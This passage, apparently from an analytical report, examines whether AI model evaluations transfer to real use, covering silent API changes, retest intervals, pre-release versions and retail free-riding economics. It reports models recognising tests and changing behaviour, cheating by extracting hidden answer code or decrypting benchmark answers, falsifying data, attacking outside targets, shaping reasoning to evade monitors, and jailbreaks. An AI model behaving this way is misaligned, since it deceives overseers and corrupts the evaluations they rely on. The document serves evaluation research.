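In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, and many readers took the results as proof that the model was getting worse. Critics replied that a model's behaviour can change without a loss of ability. For example, if a model starts adding formatting marks around its code, a test that runs the raw reply will fail even if the code is as good as before. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the versions were publicly identified as different, so the study is not evidence of silent changes.

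To look for silent changes, researchers checked 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for over four months in 2025, using the log-probabilities of a single token. They found 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. But only 33 of the 189 endpoints belonged to OpenAI and xAI, which sell closed models, so most of the changes would probably have been to open-weight models even if closed models changed just as often.

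The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes. If they had changed at the average rate, they would have had about six changes, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. This is good evidence that those endpoints were more stable than most. Microsoft's endpoint for GPT-4o showed one change, while OpenAI's endpoint for a dated version of GPT-4o showed none.

The method cannot show whether the host changed the weights or the software. In one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change in how the host converted numbers into text. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two, including Nebius, would not give details. Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

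*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the replies. It uses prompts that leave a model almost evenly split between two first tokens. At temperature zero, the model should always output the more likely token, but tiny calculation errors make it switch between the two. Even a small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. The test costs little to run because each check needs only 15 very short replies.

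The later study checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. That is a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate, though the two studies used different endpoints and different tests. The later study counted only changes that lasted at least four days, so it would have missed brief faults.

Together AI's public change log confirmed one of the eight. On January 29, 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many weights, even though the old name included a version number. A customer who didn't read the log could have kept using the old name without noticing the change. An error message would have been less convenient for customers, but it would have made the change harder to miss.

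### Fixed versions and downloaded copies

Updates can also make a model safer. OpenAI gives scores for three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, all released under that name. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, 83.9% of the original version's replies were acceptable, compared with 85.2% after an update in May and 96.7% after another in June. A customer who kept the original would therefore have a model that gave about five times as many unacceptable replies on this test as the June version. However, the score on a test of hateful content fell from 100% to 96.5% in June, so an update that improves a model in one area may make it worse in another.

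Many hosts offer fixed versions of a model, often with a date in the name, that they promise not to change. A customer can therefore test a new version before moving to it. Downloading the weights of an open-weight model gives the customer even more control, but the customer then has to run the model and install any fixes.

| Source of change | Fixed version at a host | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
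| New weights | Prevented if the host keeps its promise | Prevented |
| New system prompt or filters | Still possible | Up to the owner |
| Faults in serving software | Still possible | Still possible, but the owner controls updates |
| Retirement | Delayed | Prevented |
| New kinds of requests | Still possible | Still possible |

Keeping the model version fixed would not have prevented Anthropic's faults, because they were in the systems around the model. Updating the serving software can also change the answers a downloaded copy gives, as the comparisons of serving programs showed.

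Even a copy that never changes can become less suitable. Its users may start asking about new things, as when the shop with the refund assistant began selling gift cards. People also keep finding new ways around a model's refusals, so a safety test from last year can overstate how well the same weights resist attacks today.

### Goods that receive updates

Many physical products also change after purchase. Phones, televisions and cars receive software updates over the internet, which can alter a phone's battery life or a car's driver assistance. A magazine's review of such a product has the same weakness as a test of a hosted model, because it describes the software installed when the product was reviewed.

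Hosted models therefore differ from televisions in degree. A television's owner still has the same screen and speakers after an update, and can usually look up the software version. On many devices, the owner can also postpone the update. A hosted model's customer holds no part of it, and the host can change all of it without sending the customer anything. If the host published a version number for the whole service, including the filters and the serving software, its customers would be in much the same position as the television's owner.

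### How often to repeat a test

Suppose a customer repeats a test every T days, and the test always detects a lasting change in the model. In the worst case, the change comes just after a test and goes unnoticed for T days. If it is equally likely to come at any time, it goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average. Running the test and acting on the result take additional time.

Real tests can miss a change. If each test has a probability q of detecting it, and the tests are independent, the customer needs 1/q tests on average. The first comes after T/2 days on average and each later one T days after the last, so the average time unnoticed is

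T/2 + (1/q − 1) × T = T × (1/q − 1/2).

There is no longer a firm maximum, because a change can go undetected through any number of tests. If each test independently has probability q of detecting the change, the chance that all n tests miss it is (1 − q)^n.

| Interval | Chance that each test detects the change | Average time unnoticed | Time needed for at least 95% certainty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
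| 7 days | 100% | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| 7 days | 50% | 10.5 days | 35 days |
| 30 days | 100% | 15 days | 30 days |
| 30 days | 50% | 45 days | 150 days |

A temporary fault can begin and end between two tests. If tests run every T days and the fault lasts d days, where d is less than T, the chance that a test falls within it is d/T. A monthly test would miss an eight-day fault about 73% of the time, even if it detected every fault present when it ran.

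The right interval between tests depends on how much damage a change could do before the next one. Suppose the shop's refund assistant handles 1,000 conversations a day, and a change makes it grant wrongful refunds in 2% of them. That is 20 wrongful refunds a day, or up to 600 between monthly tests. To limit the total to 100, the shop would have to notice the change and respond within five days.

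Repeating all 3,000 trials every five days would mean 600 test conversations a day, more than half the number the shop has with real customers. The shop could instead run a cheap hourly check and repeat the full trials only when the check detects a change. Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of an hourly check with their later method at $0.52 per endpoint per year. At the rates of change in the two monitoring studies, the shop would repeat the full trials about one to three times a year.

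The alarm needs a strict threshold because an hourly check runs 8,760 times a year. At the usual 5% false positive rate, the alarm would go off about 438 times a year even if the model never changed. In their earlier study, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, which avoids most false alarms but can miss small changes.

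Some important changes would not trigger the alarm. It sends very short prompts and checks the start of each reply, so it would probably miss a host cutting off long conversations or a new filter that blocks questions about refunds. The shop still needs to repeat its full trials on a schedule to catch such changes. It could also share this work with other customers. *You've Changed* (2025), which describes another way to detect changes from a model's text, suggests that developers run joint observatories and share the data they collect.

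## Tested versions that differ from the public one, and models that recognise tests

The third premise of the transfer argument is that the model behaves in use as it did under test. This premise can be false if the tester had different safeguards, tools or settings from later users, or if the model recognises the test and acts differently.

### Levels of access

An auditor without special access has to wait for the release and test the public service, where request limits may keep the sample too small. Charnock and colleagues divide the access a developer can give before release into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Black-box access sometimes includes the model's written reasoning along with its replies. Grey-box access can include some of the model's activations, which are the numbers it calculates while producing an answer. White-box access covers all the activations and lets the auditor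 train the model further.

They define three levels by combining these with how much information the developer shares, and they believe the levels match three standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
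| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The information that matters to an outside evaluation can include details of the training data, the settings of the deployed service and the developer's own test results. Time also matters, and these evaluations last from less than a week to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

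Readers can't infer from the level of access alone whether the safeguards were on. An auditor with only black-box access can query a version that was never trained to refuse, and one with white-box access could be studying the finished public model. The meaning of the labels also varies. OpenAI writes that it gave UK AISI "extensive grey box access" to test the safeguards of GPT-5.6. This access covered the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and live feedback from the filters, but not the internals of GPT-5.6 itself.

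### What a test without safeguards can establish

One of OpenAI's biology tests shows why auditors ask for versions that don't refuse. It has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how, and its threshold for concern is 80%. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% when refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% when they counted as right. The true score was somewhere in between, so this test couldn't show whether the model had crossed the threshold, but testing a version that answered every question would have settled it.

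Thorough testing of a version without safeguards can indicate the most that a restricted version could do, but testing the restricted version can't indicate the most that the unrestricted one could do. After OpenAI strengthened GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, Sol solved no hacking tasks under the attack. It solved 83.0% under the same attack with blocking switched off, and 83.6% without the attack. The score of zero is good evidence about the safeguards against that attack, but not about what the model can do on a channel that lacks them.

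Such channels are common. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filters and train away the refusals. OpenAI gives vetted biology and security researchers a more permissive version of its service. Attackers can also get past a model's safeguards. In every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, UK AISI found attacks that worked across many different hacking requests. Finding them often took only hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the ones it heard about, but UK AISI expects further testing to find more.

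An unrestricted version's score may not be an upper limit on what the restricted version can do. The unrestricted version may come from an earlier checkpoint or from separate training, rather than being the finished model with its safeguards removed, and then it could be worse at some tasks. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, all with the biology filters off. On several expert-level tests, either Sol or the railfree version set a new record. If ordinary Sol did better on even one test, the railfree score alone would have been too low to serve as a limit. Taking the best score from any version is safer, as OpenAI's summary of the SecureBio results does.

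### Extra tools, attempts and computing time

The argument also fails if users have resources that the tester lacked. A customer might connect the model to better tools, find a better prompt or let it work for longer. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound for this reason. For the later August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran the capability tests at the highest reasoning setting to get an upper bound. That removes one cause of underestimation, but users might still find better prompts or build better tools.

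Extra attempts can matter a lot when success is rare. Suppose an auditor and an attacker use the same model weights with no safeguards, and the model succeeds at an attack once in 1,000 attempts. An auditor who tries ten times has a 99% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who tries 3,000 times, and can check automatically whether each attempt worked, has a 95% chance of at least one success.

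A test of an unrestricted version therefore shows the upper limit of what a deployed one can do only if the tester had at least as much help as any user will have, or if the model scored so far below the threshold that more help would hardly matter. GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than 75 points below the threshold on the DNA design test, which leaves a wide margin for error. On predicting which virus shells will package successfully, it scored 0.529, compared with a threshold of 0.600 and a simple open model's score of 0.288. Better prompting could plausibly raise its score to the threshold.

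### The early version of o1

In December 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published a joint test of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Unlike the public version, the one they received lacked some of the safeguards planned for the release and had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their prompts, added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, and ran everything again.

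The US institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges. It solved 45% of them at least once, compared with 35% for the best of the older models. The tested version lacked the full safeguards, so it may have been more willing to help than the public one, but its faulty tool calls probably made it less able. The 45% is therefore not a limit on what the public o1 could do. The institutes made the same point, and wrote that a version better adapted to tools might do better. They also spent much less than it would have cost to pay people to do the tasks, and expected users to find better techniques over time.

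More attempts would probably not have changed the result much. On average, o1 succeeded in 35% of single attempts. If every attempt at every challenge had had an independent 35% chance of success, o1 would have solved nearly 99% of the challenges within ten attempts. It actually solved 45%, so most challenges were either well within its ability or well beyond it. Working tools might have let it solve some of the harder ones.

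### The Llama 4 Maverick that nobody could download

In the o1 case, the testers knew how their version differed from the public one and reported it. The differences were much less obvious to the public in April 2025, when Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That score put Maverick second in the ranking, but Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and the version people could download was different. When LMArena later added the downloadable version, it ranked about 32nd.

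LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model, and that Meta had not interpreted LMArena's policy as it expected model makers to. LMArena then changed the policy. Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants, and that this one was optimised for chat and also did well on LMArena. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test questions.

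Meta had disclosed the difference, but only in the wording of the announcement and the small print of a chart. Anyone who chose the model for its ranking would have got a much less popular version. An auditor's special version usually makes a model look more dangerous than the public one, so any error tends to overstate the risk. Meta's special version made the product look better than it was.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

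The same version can also get very different results depending on how the tester scores it. METR (2026), which measures what AI models can do without human help, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before its general release. OpenAI gave METR the final version, the railfree version and the full text of the model's reasoning.

METR measures a "time horizon". It gives a model software tasks and records how long each one takes a skilled person. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol often cheated, which here means that it exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended on how it counted these attempts:

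| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

An invented example shows why the estimates can differ so much. Suppose the test has five very long tasks, and the model solves one honestly, fails one and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate on these tasks is 20%, so its time horizon must be shorter than they are. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is longer than any task in the test. If the tester leaves out the cheating, the rate is 50%, but it is based on only two tasks. METR also ran short of data this way, because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of its most informative long tasks.

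How to count cheating depends on what the result is for. A firm that wants working software should count it as failure, because the firm can't use a program that only appears to work. An auditor who wants to know the most the model could do can't safely do the same, since a model that cheated might also have been able to finish the task properly, so the lowest estimate is not an upper limit on its ability. METR considered none of the three estimates reliable. It still concluded that Sol would not fully automate AI research, based on other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities. It also warned that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a customer with different prompts may see more or less cheating.

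METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review was only for confidential information, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone. But METR adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The post is dated June 26, as is OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), which announced a release to a small group of partners at the American government's request. The general release followed two weeks later.

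### How well models recognise tests

A language model, unlike a television in a shop, can sometimes infer that it is being tested, for example because the scenario is too neat or a tool returns an implausible result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use when asked. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, showed them to each model, and asked up to five questions about where each transcript came from. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recognition. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best.

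These scores come from asking models directly, so they should overstate how often models notice tests on their own, provided the models answer honestly. The transcripts of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's traffic. Every model judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, so the scores may partly reflect writing style.

A rough calculation shows how much recognition could distort a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share b of the conversations it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. It recognises a share t of tests and mistakes a share f of real conversations for tests. Then

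rate under test = (1 − t) × b

rate in use = (1 − f) × b,

so the rate in use is (1 − f)/(1 − t) times the rate under test. If the model recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, which is typical of an AUROC of about 0.88, it misbehaves four times as often in use. At 98% and 2%, it misbehaves 49 times as often. The shop that saw no wrongful refunds in 3,000 trials would have to raise its limit from 0.1% to 0.4% in the first case and 4.9% in the second.

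This is a worst case, because the model acts on every suspicion. If recognising a test doesn't change what a model does, the two rates are equal however well it recognises tests.

### What models write about being tested

Outside the laboratory, most evidence comes from what reasoning models write before they answer. OpenAI has another model search this text for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. GPT-5.6 Sol metagamed more than GPT-5.5 in alignment tests, most noticeably in impossible programming tasks. Metagaming is broader than recognising a test. In reasoning from OpenAI's research on metagaming, a model mentions both "the evaluation" and "the training environment", so it is unclear which it believed it was in.

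Outside testers looked specifically for remarks about being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contains more recent figures.

| Test | Model | Share of samples with such remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, GPT-5.6 tests | GPT-5.5 checkpoint | 43% |
| Apollo, GPT-5.6 tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% |
| UK AISI, chance to sabotage safety research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.2% |
| UK AISI, sabotage already under way | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9% |
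| Apollo, GPT-6 tests, very high effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo, GPT-6 tests, very high effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo, GPT-6 tests, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

GPT-5.5 scored 43% in one round of Apollo's tests and 27.7% in the other, so only figures from the same round are comparable. Compared with GPT-5.5 in the same round, GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower rate and Astra had a higher one. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 card that Sol might recognise fewer tests or just mention them less, so its lower rate is not necessarily good news.

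Models from other developers also recognise tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, the organisation behind the finding, tested models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Many hosts can serve Kimi K2.6, so this problem also affects a customer who tests it on one host and deploys it on another.

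What a model writes is an unreliable guide to whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) searched six open-weight models for a pattern of activations that separates test prompts from real ones, and found one in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal pattern hardly predicted which answers did. The pattern may partly reflect the style of the prompts, since real users write differently from benchmark writers, so it need not be a belief about being tested.

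Such remarks are also rare in many other settings. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models made them in less than 5% of cases under every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found them extremely rare, but warns that models are probably sometimes aware without writing it down.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

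A model can recognise a test and still behave as usual. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, a researcher has to change the model's belief that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment from November 2026 that did something close to this. Two Anthropic models were given a task with a tempting shortcut, and in some runs the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this line, the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The newer model took the shortcut less often in both conditions, but its rate without the line was almost five times what a test using the line would have shown.

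The experiment covered one task, and the author calls the results very tentative. It also told the models they were in a test, whereas in practice they have to work that out for themselves. Some of the drop could have come from the models treating the line as a hint about what the user wanted.

Other research gives mixed results. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got higher safety scores. Awareness may not have caused this, because blatantly harmful prompts are easier both to recognise as tests and to refuse. The paper also cites stronger evidence from experiments in which altering the internal signs of awareness changed how often models complied with harmful requests. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in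 Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

Anthropic tries to measure directly whether awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator examines the model's internals, and another model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached this score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. If awareness made the model behave better, the audits overstate its safety, but awareness could also have made it behave worse.

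Recognising a test can make a model look worse. When UK AISI placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 where they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it. If it attacked only because it knew nobody could be harmed, the result is weaker evidence about real use. But a model can be wrong about being in a simulation. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond their instructions.

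A model that recognises a test of ability can get a higher score as a result. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a public test of web research and decrypted the answers. A customer whose questions have no answer key would not get the same performance.

A model that recognises a test may still misunderstand its purpose. In one of Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. In another, Apollo gave it a reason to answer incorrectly, and its accuracy did not drop. If a model tries to look good but misjudges what the tester is measuring, the changes in its behaviour may have little effect on the result.

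Some testers have decided that their results are too unreliable when a model recognises tests. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess an advanced model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test. Apollo did publish its results for Astra, which falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and it considered the low rates of misbehaviour little evidence either way because Astra recognised so many tests.

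### More realistic tests

Developers can reduce the problem by making tests harder to distinguish from real use. OpenAI does this with what it calls deployment simulation. It takes past conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. An automated judge then labels the new replies. When the task involves tools, another model imitates the tools' responses, because running the tools again could change files or send messages.

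For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff. The judge flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed a model a real and a simulated version and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

Astra still showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, though excluding those tasks can't account for awareness that neither model put into words.

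Another limit of the method is that it replaces only the last turn, so it can miss problems that build up over a long task. Users may also ask a new model for things they never asked the old one. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations, the simulated rates of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5. The method can also miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks would have only about a 42% chance of appearing in a sample of 54,218.

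Outside auditors rarely have a company's real conversations. They can replay public ones, but Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remained even after they replaced the last nine messages.

### Reading the model's reasoning

A tester who can read a model's reasoning may notice that the model is treating the task as a possible test, and can then discount the result. UK AISI found that monitors that could read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning remained effective, whereas those that saw only its actions were much less reliable.

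Newer models' reasoning may reveal less. OpenAI tests whether a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra also tends to write less reasoning, and sometimes writes almost none. It could underperform without getting caught when told to do so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. Its most worrying results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do but not whether it does so unprompted.

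With white-box access, an auditor can also try adjusting a model's activations so that it behaves in a test as it does with real users. Researchers have done this with a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. Anyone can try this on an open-weight model, but an auditor of a closed model would need the developer to provide AL3 access. Adjusting activations can also damage the model. At some strengths, Heidari and colleagues' adjustments made Qwen3-32B return empty replies.

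### Monitoring in use

The third reply is to keep monitoring the model after release. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a December news summary, OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, and with automated agents that look for misbehaviour. For Astra, it also monitors all external use that involves tools. These conversations are real, so the results don't depend on the model mistaking a test for real use.

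Monitoring may catch a problem only after the harm has begun, and it misses some problems altogether. GPT-5.6's misuse monitor caught 80.6% of the hacking cases in a deliberately difficult set. A model may also behave differently because it expects to be monitored. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that it had learned to hide them, and ruling that out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

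Monitoring also covers only the channel it runs on. OpenAI can watch how people use Astra through its own service, but the maker of an open-weight model cannot see what a downloaded copy does. A customer who moves to another host therefore has to find out whether that host monitors the model, or monitor it themselves.

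## Who pays for the testing and who benefits

Audits, repeated trials and monitoring cost money, and the people who pay for them are often not the ones who benefit. Shops have the same problem with displays and advice. Economists have worked out when a shop will keep paying for them, and some of their reasoning applies to a company that tests an AI model that other companies sell.

### Free riding in shops

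Economists usually trace the argument to Telser's *Why Should Manufacturers Want Fair Trade?* (1960). "Fair trade" was then an American name for letting manufacturers set minimum retail prices. Klein (2009), in *Competitive Resale Price Maintenance in the Absence of Free Riding*, explains the argument using expensive audio equipment, which customers want to see and hear before they buy. A shop that demonstrates the equipment has higher costs than a discounter that doesn't, so the discounter can charge less and encourage its customers to visit the shop first. The shop loses sales that it paid to create, so it cuts back on demonstrations. Customers then lose a service they wanted, and the manufacturer sells less.

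Suppose a shop and an online seller each buy a television for $400. The shop spends $4,000 a month on a display set and on staff to explain it, and each month 100 customers look at the set and decide to buy one. At a price of $440, the shop breaks even if all 100 buy from it. But the online seller charges $410. If 40 customers leave to save $30, the shop earns 60 × $40 = $2,400 towards its $4,000 cost and loses $1,600 a month. To break even on 60 sales, it would have to charge about $467, and more customers would then leave.

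Now suppose the shop removes the display, and 30 of the 100 customers no longer buy the television because they can't tell whether they would like it. If the manufacturer earns $150 per set, it loses $4,500 a month, which is more than the display cost. Neither seller has a reason to provide the display, even though it was worth paying for.

The manufacturer could forbid both sellers to charge less than $440, a practice called resale price maintenance. Nobody would then save money by leaving the shop to buy elsewhere, but a customer who already knows the television would pay $30 more. With some exceptions, American law banned such agreements outright from 1911 until 2007, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Leegin* that judges should weigh each case.

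Justice Breyer, who dissented in *Leegin*, accepted that free riding could happen but questioned how often it was serious enough to deter shops from investing. Other critics pointed out that manufacturers had set minimum prices for pet food, boxed candy and men's underwear, products that need little explanation. In one case, economists for the jeans maker Levi Strauss argued that customers used the fitting rooms of full-service shops and then bought from discounters that had none, but the discounters that worried Levi Strauss did have them.

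Klein agrees that free riding doesn't explain most minimum prices. In his view, a shop may promote a product too little even if no customer buys elsewhere, because it earns less from an extra sale than the manufacturer does. In the television example, the shop earns $40 from an extra sale and the manufacturer earns $150. If winning that sale takes $100 of staff time, the manufacturer would want the shop to spend it, but the shop would lose $60.

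### When the shop loses and when it gains

Mathematical models of showrooming differ on whether it hurts the shop, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about customers and suppliers. In *Competitive Strategies for Brick-and-Mortar Stores to Counter "Showrooming"*, Mehra, Kumar and Raju model a shop that competes with an online retailer and find that showrooming lowers the shop's profits.

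Shin (2007), in *How Does Free Riding on Customer Service Affect Competition?*, finds that the shop can gain from free riding. In the model, some customers have less time than others for another shopping trip. After hearing the shop's explanation, those with little time buy there even if the shop charges more. The discounter also expects many customers to come over after visiting the shop, so it has less reason to cut its price. Without free riding, price competition between the two sellers would wipe out the shop's profit.

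The result is less convincing for online shopping. Shy (2013), in *Window Shopping*, notes that Shin's two retailers are identical in every respect, including the cost of getting to them, and that either could offer the advice. The model is therefore a better fit for competition between two physical shops. A customer standing in the aisle can order from an online rival on a phone with almost no extra travel.

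In Shy's model, only the shop offers help after the sale, such as easy returns or installation. Half the customers can travel to the shop for free, and the other half must pay to travel. A customer who visits and likes the product buys it there if the help is worth more to them than the difference in price. The model leaves out what the goods cost the sellers. Suppose that customers value the help at anything from $0 to $100, that travel costs $30 for those who must pay, and that the product suits half of all customers. Shy's formulas then give a shop price of about $57 and an online price of about $29. Of the customers who travel for free and like the product, 28% buy it online.

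By Shy's measure of overall welfare, no shopper who has visited the shop should then buy online, because they have already made the trip and the shop would have sold them the same product with the help included. The waste from buying online instead shrinks or disappears if the shop's costs per sale are higher than the online seller's, as they may well be in practice.

*Benefit of Consumer Showrooming for a Physical Retailer*, by Subodha Kumar and colleagues, adds a supplier that sells wholesale to the shop and also sells directly to customers on an online platform. Kumar is also one of the authors who found that showrooming hurts the shop, so the different result comes from a different model. Here, showrooming has two opposite effects on the shop:

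- The shop lowers its price to keep customers from leaving. The supplier can then raise the wholesale price without losing sales in the shop, as Temple University's Translational Research Center (2025) explains in a summary of the study, and so takes more of the profit.
- When returns become cheap to handle, the supplier would like to move sales from the shop to its online channel. Showrooming makes this harder, which protects the shop. One likely reason is that people who have tried a product seldom return it, so cheaper returns make little difference to the profit on selling to them.

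The study suggests that the shop rent floor space to the supplier and let the supplier set the price there. The supplier then has its own reason to sell in the shop.

### How many customers switch

In 2012, Consumer Reports surveyed more than 10,000 of its readers, and Shy reports that 18% had bought electronics online after examining them in a shop. People who read product tests probably compare sellers more than most, so the figure may be lower for the general public.

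In the surveys that *Resale price maintenance and free riding* (Gundlach, Manning and Cannon, 2011) reviews, more shoppers browsed online and then bought in a shop than did the reverse. The figures were over 78% and 8% in a survey by IBM, and 43% and 16% in another. Shops may therefore free ride on websites more often than websites free ride on shops.

However, free riding costs a shop more than it costs a website. In *Free Rider Issues and Internet Retailing*, comments written in about 2002, Chevalier points out that an online review or photograph is mostly a fixed cost, whereas a shop pays for its staff's time with each customer. If a thousand extra people read a web page and buy elsewhere, the website spends almost nothing on them, but a thousand extra demonstrations would take a shop's staff weeks.

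There is good evidence that manufacturers worried about free riding. In *Free Riding and Sales Strategies for the Internet*, Carlton and Chevalier (2001) studied fragrances, DVD players and refrigerators. Manufacturers that restricted which shops could sell their products also tried to keep those products away from online sellers that offered deep discounts. Manufacturers also tended to charge very high prices on their own websites, which protected the shops. The study doesn't show how many customers switched from shops to online sellers.

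Saruya and Sullivan (2025), in *Cross-channel competition and complementarities in US retail*, combined records of online purchases, mostly from 2007 and 2008, with the locations of shops. The table shows the average change in online spending at a retailer when one more shop opened within 20 kilometres of a customer.

| Type of retailer | Retailer's own shop | Rival's shop, excluding effects on Amazon | Rival's shop, including effects on Amazon |
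|---|---|---|---|
| General | +32.0% | −5.2% | −3.3% |
| Books | +57.9% | −4.9% | +2.8% |
| Electronics | +12.5% | −1.1% | 0.0% |
| Office supplies | +42.9% | −2.7% | −2.6% |

Most retailers lost online sales when a rival opened a shop nearby, but Amazon sold more books where there were more bookshops. Saruya and Sullivan see the Amazon result as a sign of showrooming, since Amazon's main rival in books, Barnes & Noble, charged on average 23% more for best-sellers. They found no clear sign of it in most other cases. The estimates for electronics and for rival office-supply shops are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

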